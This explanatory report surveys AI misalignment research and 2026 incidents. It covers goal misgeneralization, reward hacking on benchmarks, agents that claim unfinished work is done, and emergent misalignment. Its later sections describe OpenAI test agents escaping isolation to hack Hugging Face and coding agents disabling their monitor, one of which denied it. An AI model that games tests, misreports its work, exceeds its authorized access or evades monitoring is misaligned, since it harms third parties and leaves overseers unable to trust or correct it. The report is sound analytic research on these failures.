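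Suppose the intended goal for a mouse is to find cheese and the proxy is to go to the top left corner. The cheese is in that corner in 99 percent of the training mazes but only 10 percent of the mazes in deployment, so α is 0.01 and β is 0.9. A mouse scores 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages a nearly perfect 0.99 in training but only 0.1 in deployment.

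The researchers prove that this can happen whenever α is no larger than ε and training accepts any policy (way of choosing actions) whose average score is within ε of the best. At least one acceptable policy then pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short by more than β × *C* in deployment. With ε at 0.01 and *C* at 0.9, that is more than 0.81. The researchers prove only that training would accept this policy based on its score, not that training will find it.

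The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret,

*G*(π, θ) = *V*ₘₐₓ(θ) − *V*(π, θ)

where *V*(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π in level θ and *V*ₘₐₓ(θ) is the best score any policy could expect there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01 in the original training mazes, but a regret of 1 wherever the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. A perfect policy has no regret in any level. A policy within 0.01 of that ideal can thus fall at most 0.01 short, whatever mixture of these levels it meets later.

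The researchers compared the methods in three games, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. In two of the games, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1 percent was enough to produce the right one. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest of them, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

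Outside simple games, developers rarely know the best possible score. When the same method had to estimate it from the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. In that game, a mouse earns points by opening chests and needs a key for each. Most training levels had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests, and the mouse was unlikely to get a high score in them by chance. The method therefore underestimated how much better the mouse could have done, and it made too little use of the levels that would have corrected the mouse's goal.

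The guarantee also assumes that developers can train the agent in the distinguishing situations and reward it correctly there. Developers can easily move cheese in a simulator, but for a situation in which failure would be catastrophic, they would need a simulation realistic enough that what the agent learns carries over to the real situation.

### Rewards that pay for cheating

More varied situations don't help if the reward is wrong in all of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless example in which several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins remarkably often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, which reinforced the habit. ChatGPT could write without mentioning goblins,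 so inability doesn't plausibly explain the habit.

The same kind of diagnosis is more serious when a model cheats. In 2025, METR found that leading models exploited faults in the scoring of its tasks and, when asked, said that this was not what the user wanted. METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 70 percent when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences between them may be due to chance. But the rate was high with every prompt, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding. Clear instructions barely helped here, although they had ended Gemini's resistance to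 shutdown.

Cheating is hard to count if an honest solution can also pass the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal score is zero.

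OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the realistic software tasks in which one test demanded a wrong result, but only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some models cheated by returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeded. Others recorded how often the test had called the program and gave a different answer each time. Such code is hard to write by accident, so it is good evidence that the cheating was deliberate.

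Stricter prompts greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. In a version with two tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the problems with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of this cheating was arguably a response to conflicting instructions. On the realistic tasks, however, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

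Letting models hand a faulty task over to a human helped much more. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The OpenAI models' scores on the original tasks fell relatively little, so they were not just handing over everything. They evidently could recognize many of the faulty tests, and cheated on them when they had no accepted way to stop.

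### Before and after reinforcement learning

ImpossibleBench measures how often finished models cheat, but it does not show where they learned to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using eight settings in which a model can score well by unintended means. In one, a customer-service agent has to send customers a link for rating its work, and can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, the file describing one of the agent's tasks is empty, and a lenient scoring program will accept an invented answer.

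Models exploited the scoring more often after reinforcement learning than before it, with increases of 32 to 170 percent across the pairs of versions compared. The training had included many coding problems, and the relative increase averaged 301 percent in coding settings, compared with 43 percent elsewhere. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning. We would expect both patterns if reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit scoring.

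But reinforcement learning also makes models more skilled, and some of the earlier versions were too weak to get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat. Suppose a model gets far enough to cheat in 40 percent of runs and cheats in half of those, for an overall rate of 20 percent. If training lets it get that far in 80 percent of runs, its overall rate will double to 40 percent even though its propensity to cheat hasn't changed. Greater skill can't explain the whole increase, because the average rate rose in seven of the eight settings, including at least one in which cheating only required picking an answer to a multiple-choice question. Counting only the runs in which a model got far enough to cheat would show how much of the increase remains.

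The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty rewards. That would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with scoring that can be exploited and one without. Rogero describes a test that bears more directly on what the model pursues. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program preferred, then looked at what it did when the two conflicted. o3 strongly favored the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. A model that merely failed to understand its instructions would have had no reason to favor the grader.

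### From cheating to other misconduct

Experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 suggest that learning to cheat can lead models to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the models only in chats would have missed it.

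Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still cheat and earn the reward, but cheating no longer goes against its instructions. This change of wording reduced the spread of misconduct even though the reward stayed the same, which suggests that models had learned something broader from being rewarded for acts they had reason to think forbidden. The original fault was a misspecified reward, but the spread to sabotage looks more like goal misgeneralization.

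Researchers do not understand well why the remedy works, and Anthropic recommends it only as one protection among several. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it. This complicates any diagnosis that relies on changing the training. If a failure disappears from the usual tests afterward, the new training may have removed its cause or taught the model to misbehave only under certain conditions. Investigators should therefore also test the model in situations that resemble the original training.

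### Is careless work an objective failure?

Most users are more likely to meet an agent that does only part of a task and reports it as finished. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password experiments, argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that this is a failure of objectives. He writes mainly about his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, played down problems and claimed success.

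Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which operations don't have to wait for one another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model called its work an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not. Another agent told him a job was done after running a setup script that had reported errors. When he asked, it turned out that the agent knew about them.

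Greenblatt blames the way developers grade work that is hard to check. If a grader can't easily tell that a difficult part is missing, a model may get more reward for leaving it out than for trying it and visibly failing. The model may then learn to make work look successful. He notes that the skipped parts tended to be the ones where failure was likely and hard to verify automatically, as this explanation predicts. He suspects the behavior comes from a collection of habits that were rewarded in training, rather than from a deliberate plan.

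The behavior extends beyond one demanding user. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions, found high rates of false claims of success and of weakened monitoring or review, and judged nearly 2 percent of the sessions severe.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that a model may misreport its work because it can't judge that work accurately. The reader thought today's models largely lack the ability to tell people what they can't do. Greenblatt partly shares this doubt, writing that for many of his examples it is not clear how far the problem is one of alignment or of capability. Models reviewing other models' work are often fooled by misleading reports, even when they have no stake in the result, which suggests that their judgment is weak.

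The strongest evidence against the reader's view is that the models often admitted the truth as soon as Greenblatt asked. But his question may have suggested the answer. A user who asks whether a job is really finished seems to doubt it, and models often go along with a user's doubts. Greenblatt also found that asking a model to look for issues could make it assume there was one. The model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none.

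One could test whether a model can tell finished jobs from unfinished ones by asking it the same question after both. If it says work is missing after 95 percent of the unfinished jobs and 10 percent of the finished ones, it can tell them apart. If it says so after 95 and 80 percent, it is mostly reacting to the question. Even in the first case, it may be able to judge its work only when prompted to check. The developers could therefore require a check before every report. If the reports become accurate, the model had the necessary judgment but didn't use it unprompted.

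Greenblatt tried something similar. He gave the agents a checklist and let them stop only after they had stated in writing that they had completed it. Some wrote the statement without completing the checklist, or cited time limits that didn't exist. An agent that can't judge the quality of its code might still believe the code is good, but it is harder to see how it could believe it had completed a checklist it had skipped. At least the false statements of completion look like an objective failure. For sloppy choices and overlooked flaws, the reader's explanation remains as plausible as Greenblatt's.

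Neither of them changed the training, so the claim that grading caused the behavior is still a conjecture. To test it, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same reward for finished work. For only one copy, people would also check its reports carefully and penalize false claims. If that copy reports its failures on new kinds of tasks but completes no more of those tasks than the other copy, the training has changed its honesty and not its skill.

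*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* extends the argument to invented facts and sycophancy. Training rewards a model for lucky guesses but not for saying "I don't know." If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is 20 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. This is a good argument that the reward encourages guessing, but a model that is wrong with complete confidence would answer under either rule.

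A commenter on that essay asked why its view would not count any departure from ideal behavior as misalignment. The objection is fair if "misalignment" covers every failure that better training could have prevented, since better training can also teach missing skills. It is weaker when someone has shown that the model could have done the task and that the reward favored something else.

### When a lost skill looks like a changed disposition

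Fine-tuning can also damage a model's skills, and a damaged model may seem to have acquired bad intentions. This matters for research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to misbehavior in unrelated areas. In the original study, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that measures capability alongside misbehavior. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect and looked for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalized if it only gives more of it.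 For each kind of misbehavior, they calculated the shift

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterward. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. If a model invents facts in 20 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 44 percent afterward, the shift is 0.24 divided by 0.8, or 0.3. The model may have become more willing to mislead people. Or it may simply have forgotten facts, because the benchmark compares its answers with a reference and can't see why an answer is wrong.

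The researchers therefore also tested each model's knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. They flag a result as doubtful if the average score falls by more than 5 percentage points while misbehavior increases. These are four of the eight models, averaged over all the datasets:

| Model | Average shift toward misbehavior | Change in capability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
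| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |

Ministral had both the largest shift and the largest loss of capability, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its apparent misalignment may be lost skill. But lost capability can't fully explain the shifts across models, because the two Gemma models shifted equally far and only one of them became less capable.

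Forgetting facts could easily make a model invent more of them, but it doesn't explain abusive language well. Ministral's shift was 0.73 for invented facts and 0.64 for abusive and toxic content, so its conduct probably did change. Gemma-3-4B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with a shift of 0.27 for invented facts and 0.16 for abusive content.

As a further control, for 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These copies showed almost no shift, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general caused the misbehavior. This result doesn't fully rule out lost skill, because bad answers might damage a model's knowledge in a way that good ones do not.

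A small shift doesn't necessarily mean that a model's disposition is unusually hard to corrupt, since stronger training might still change it. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001, but the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers suspect that the training had less effect on this model than on the others. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

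Capability scores can be misleading here. A model that has learned to give bad answers may also give them on an arithmetic test, and its score will fall even though it can still do the sums. A single test after fine-tuning can't distinguish this from a real loss of capability. The researchers could check by showing the model a few correct solutions to see whether the skill returns, and doing the same with a control model.

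## What did unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody designed the break-in as an experiment, so there was no control model and no second version of the situation with one feature changed. But the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked, so the case is unusually informative about what they knew.

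The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task names a security flaw in a program, which the agent has to use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and prevent them from communicating with one another, but they got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

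### Who investigated, and what they could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and the contents of the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

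OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many passages. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but say that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

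The three investigators could not read all the text themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it lied. If Sol was biased in the agents' favor, its incriminating findings are more trustworthy than its reassuring ones.

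They had no access to the research model, so they could not put it back in the same situation and change what it believed. They did not investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, does quote some.

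### Skilled agents with impossible tasks

The agents clearly got into Hugging Face's systems through skill rather than clumsiness. They found previously unreported security flaws, and according to OpenAI, they went from controlling one small part of the company's systems to having administrative access across several others in under 13 hours.

Yet many of the agents could not do the tasks OpenAI had given them. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

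In a narrow sense, then, the agents failed because they lacked the ability to do their tasks, which were impossible for anyone. But OpenAI presumably wanted an agent with an impossible task to report failure, which takes no special skill. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another method, but not why they used a forbidden one. Models behaved similarly in the experiments with blocked tools and contradictory tests, where the OpenAI models cheated much less when they could hand a faulty task to a human.

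The scoring gave agents no reason to admit failure. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, so an agent with any chance of going unnoticed had more to gain from cheating than from admitting failure. Models guess for a similar reason when wrong answers aren't penalized.

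Knox considers this scoring a probable cause. But the attack took place during an evaluation, which measures a model without training it, so the grades in July can't have taught the agents to cheat. The grades could have mattered only if the agents already tended to seek high scores, probably because of earlier training.

OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, and that some turned to riskier methods as they went on. This may be partly because longer runs gave them more chances to discover the board.

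### What the agents knew

An early Fortune report (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their conduct cheating. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* pointed out that OpenAI had prompted the model to pursue advanced exploitation, which means acting like a hacker. If the agents thought Hugging Face was a legitimate target, they would have attacked it because they misread their instructions.

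The transcripts contradict this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw and that other methods would count as failures. In the 10 to 30 transcripts they checked for this, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. No agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

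An agent's admission of a motive is stronger evidence about why it acted than its silence, which is only weak evidence. An agent that had mistaken Hugging Face for a permitted target would have had little reason to write that Hugging Face was not permitted.

Some agents also held back. One recognized the activity as malicious and declined to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using login details without authorization. A third asked on the message board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent complied.

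These cases show that at least some agents could recognize a limit and respect it in the same situation, apparently without help from a person. It doesn't follow that every agent could, but most of the agents involved ran on the same model, so a general inability to respect limits is a poor explanation for the unauthorized actions.

The agents rarely considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases, and none of those agents reported anything. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The latter did not look for a way, so the lack of a channel is at most part of the reason. Giving agents a clearly labeled channel for reporting problems would show how much its absence mattered. If they still did not report the attack, they had lacked the inclination rather than the means.

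### A false belief about the scoring

The agents did misunderstand how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a forbidden shortcut to the correct flags. They could have submitted these and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the flags were correct. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

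Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
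| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

*Lessons for Alignment*, a chapter of OpenAI's technical report, puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The investigators think the agents were mainly targeting the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing grade rather than demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

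Correcting a false belief and running the task again is normally a good test for misreading, but it would mislead here. Had the agents known how the scorer worked, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated by submitting their flags. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the whole failure had been a misunderstanding. The agents were mistaken about what they could get away with, but they expected disqualification because they knew that their method broke the rules.

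The false belief does account for much of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "failed metagame", because the agents reasoned at length about the grading and gained no points from it. They also often had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Their technical skill was far better than their judgment, so the incident was partly a capability failure. Better judgment might have prevented the attack without making the agents any more honest.

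### Following the other agents

The desire for a passing grade does not explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered to run experiments that were likely to end their chances of passing. Some of these volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. But one still had a very large budget left, and it hesitated until others urged it to sacrifice its run.

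An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had worked together during training, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, they failed partly because they misjudged whom to obey. OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. In one case, an agent paused after writing that it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

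The number of agents that joined the attack is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at its height quickly joined in, but their decisions were not independent. The agents mostly ran on one model, read the same messages and could see that others had already joined. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board. The 90 percent figure describes what agents did after finding a large group already breaking the rules, and it may be a poor guide to what an agent would do alone.

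OpenAI could separate the two influences by giving three copies of an agent the same opportunity to attack and varying what is on the message board. The first copy would find an invitation to join the attack, the second a warning against it, and the third no message. If only the first attacked, deference to other agents would be the main problem. If all three did, the agents' own pursuit of a grade would be a better explanation.

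### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traced both tendencies to training. Its researchers searched the research model's training records and found that cheating had increased as training progressed. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, briefly considered whether this was allowed, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no function for this. It took control of the underlying system to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

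In these cases, the training signal was misspecified because it rewarded results that the agents had obtained by unwanted means. The improvised communication may have begun differently. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an official tool, and believes the research model extended this habit to channels it was not supposed to use. That resembles goal misgeneralization, since the original reward for cooperating was correct. But once the improvised channels helped agents earn rewards, training also reinforced their use.

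The research model had also trained in an environment with the same weaknesses. On May 12, an agent in a training run lacked a file its task required, so it left a note asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and by late May some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July without realizing its significance, and agents built a new one within days.

This account of the cause is plausible, but it relies on trends within training runs, where growing skill can also raise the rate of cheating. In the records of communication, for example, the overall rate of unauthorized contact stayed about the same, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The agents may have become more willing to share data, or merely better at it. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behavior "may have contributed" to the incident.

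Anthropic's research on models rewarded for exploiting loopholes provides more direct support. Financiarul reports that one such model, during a hacking exercise, attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers. This shows that rewarding models for exploiting loopholes can lead to conduct like that in July, but it doesn't show that this happened in OpenAI's case.

### Was the test at fault?

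Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" lets a company blame its model for a badly run experiment. He has a point, since the isolation failed, the benchmark contained impossible tasks, and staff had noticed warning signs. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it.

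Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes several such mitigating factors but still considers the attack a textbook case of misalignment. It argues that training on hacking, coding and games gives models goals based on success at tasks, and that the agents pursued success in a way nobody wanted. The later reports mostly support this view, but they also showed that agents were willing to help other agents, which a simple drive for success would not predict.

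Poor containment explains how the agents' actions could reach a real company, but not why the agents chose those actions after recognizing them as forbidden. If the isolation had held, Hugging Face would have suffered no harm, but the agents would have had the same objective.

A change in the setup can also affect what agents choose to do. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product, which encourage it to stay within bounds. This is some evidence against a fixed determination to break in, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

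Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would break into an outside system under the research setup, it would cut their number from 1,000 to ten. Ten could still be too many, since in July a single agent found the Hugging Face login details and posted them for all the others.

### How common is such conduct?

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious incident of its kind that OpenAI had found. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company notified dozens of outside organizations after reviewing its models' activity during training and evaluation. Some incidents involved getting around access controls, while others were closer to a nuisance, such as agents posting material on other people's websites. Financiarul reports that Fortune counted more than 100 incidents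 across leading developers. Calculating a rate from such counts would require knowing how many runs these developers carried out.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how often models try to cheat in tests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, reports its finding that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent. Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking in at least half of its attempts, so it knowingly broke a rule in at least 6 percent of tests. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had similarly high rates, and their most common way of cheating was to attack a system other than the assigned target. The July attack was thus an extreme case of something that several models did in ordinary tests, without a crowd of other agents to follow.

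The cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems are harder to classify, because a model could have misread the situation and attacked a real organization in the belief that it was part of the simulation. The model's behavior once it saw signs that the target was real would show whether this happened. If it stopped, the misreading explains the breach. If it noticed the signs and continued, or reasoned them away because the task required a target, there is reason to question its objective. The agents in July, by contrast, knew from the start that Hugging Face was a real company outside their assignment.

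In late September, OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the model had reportedly been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, while Financiarul says OpenAI cited security problems. If the report about deception is accurate, waiting for a more capable version would be the wrong remedy. But a company can sensibly hold back a model without knowing why it misbehaves, so the cancellation is better evidence of how serious OpenAI considered the problem than of what caused it.

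### Two cases OpenAI cannot yet explain

In October, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened the system that monitors agents for misconduct. One of them suppressed security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this agent had at first correctly decided that the instruction did not cover the alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them, but the first agent then changed its mind. Because it had already reached the correct interpretation, an overly literal reading of the instruction does not fully explain why it suppressed the alerts.

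The other agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program to a new setup, with instructions never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a second agent, it told that agent only to keep monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

Forgetfulness or carelessness could explain why the instruction weakened as it was passed on. The false answer is harder to excuse, but it may not have been a lie if Astra had lost track of what the second agent did. OpenAI could test this by copying Astra as it was just before it answered and asking the copy, in neutral terms, to list every component the two agents had removed. If the copy listed the monitor, then Astra knew the monitor had been removed and lied about it.

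OpenAI says that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it. OpenAI plans to rerun the agents from the same point, examine their internal activity and build paired evaluations. For example, an agent could do two versions of the same job, one with a safety monitor in the way and one with an equally inconvenient tool that records the program's speed. An agent that removes both equally often is careless with anything that obstructs its work, while one that removes the monitor far more often is avoiding monitoring in particular.
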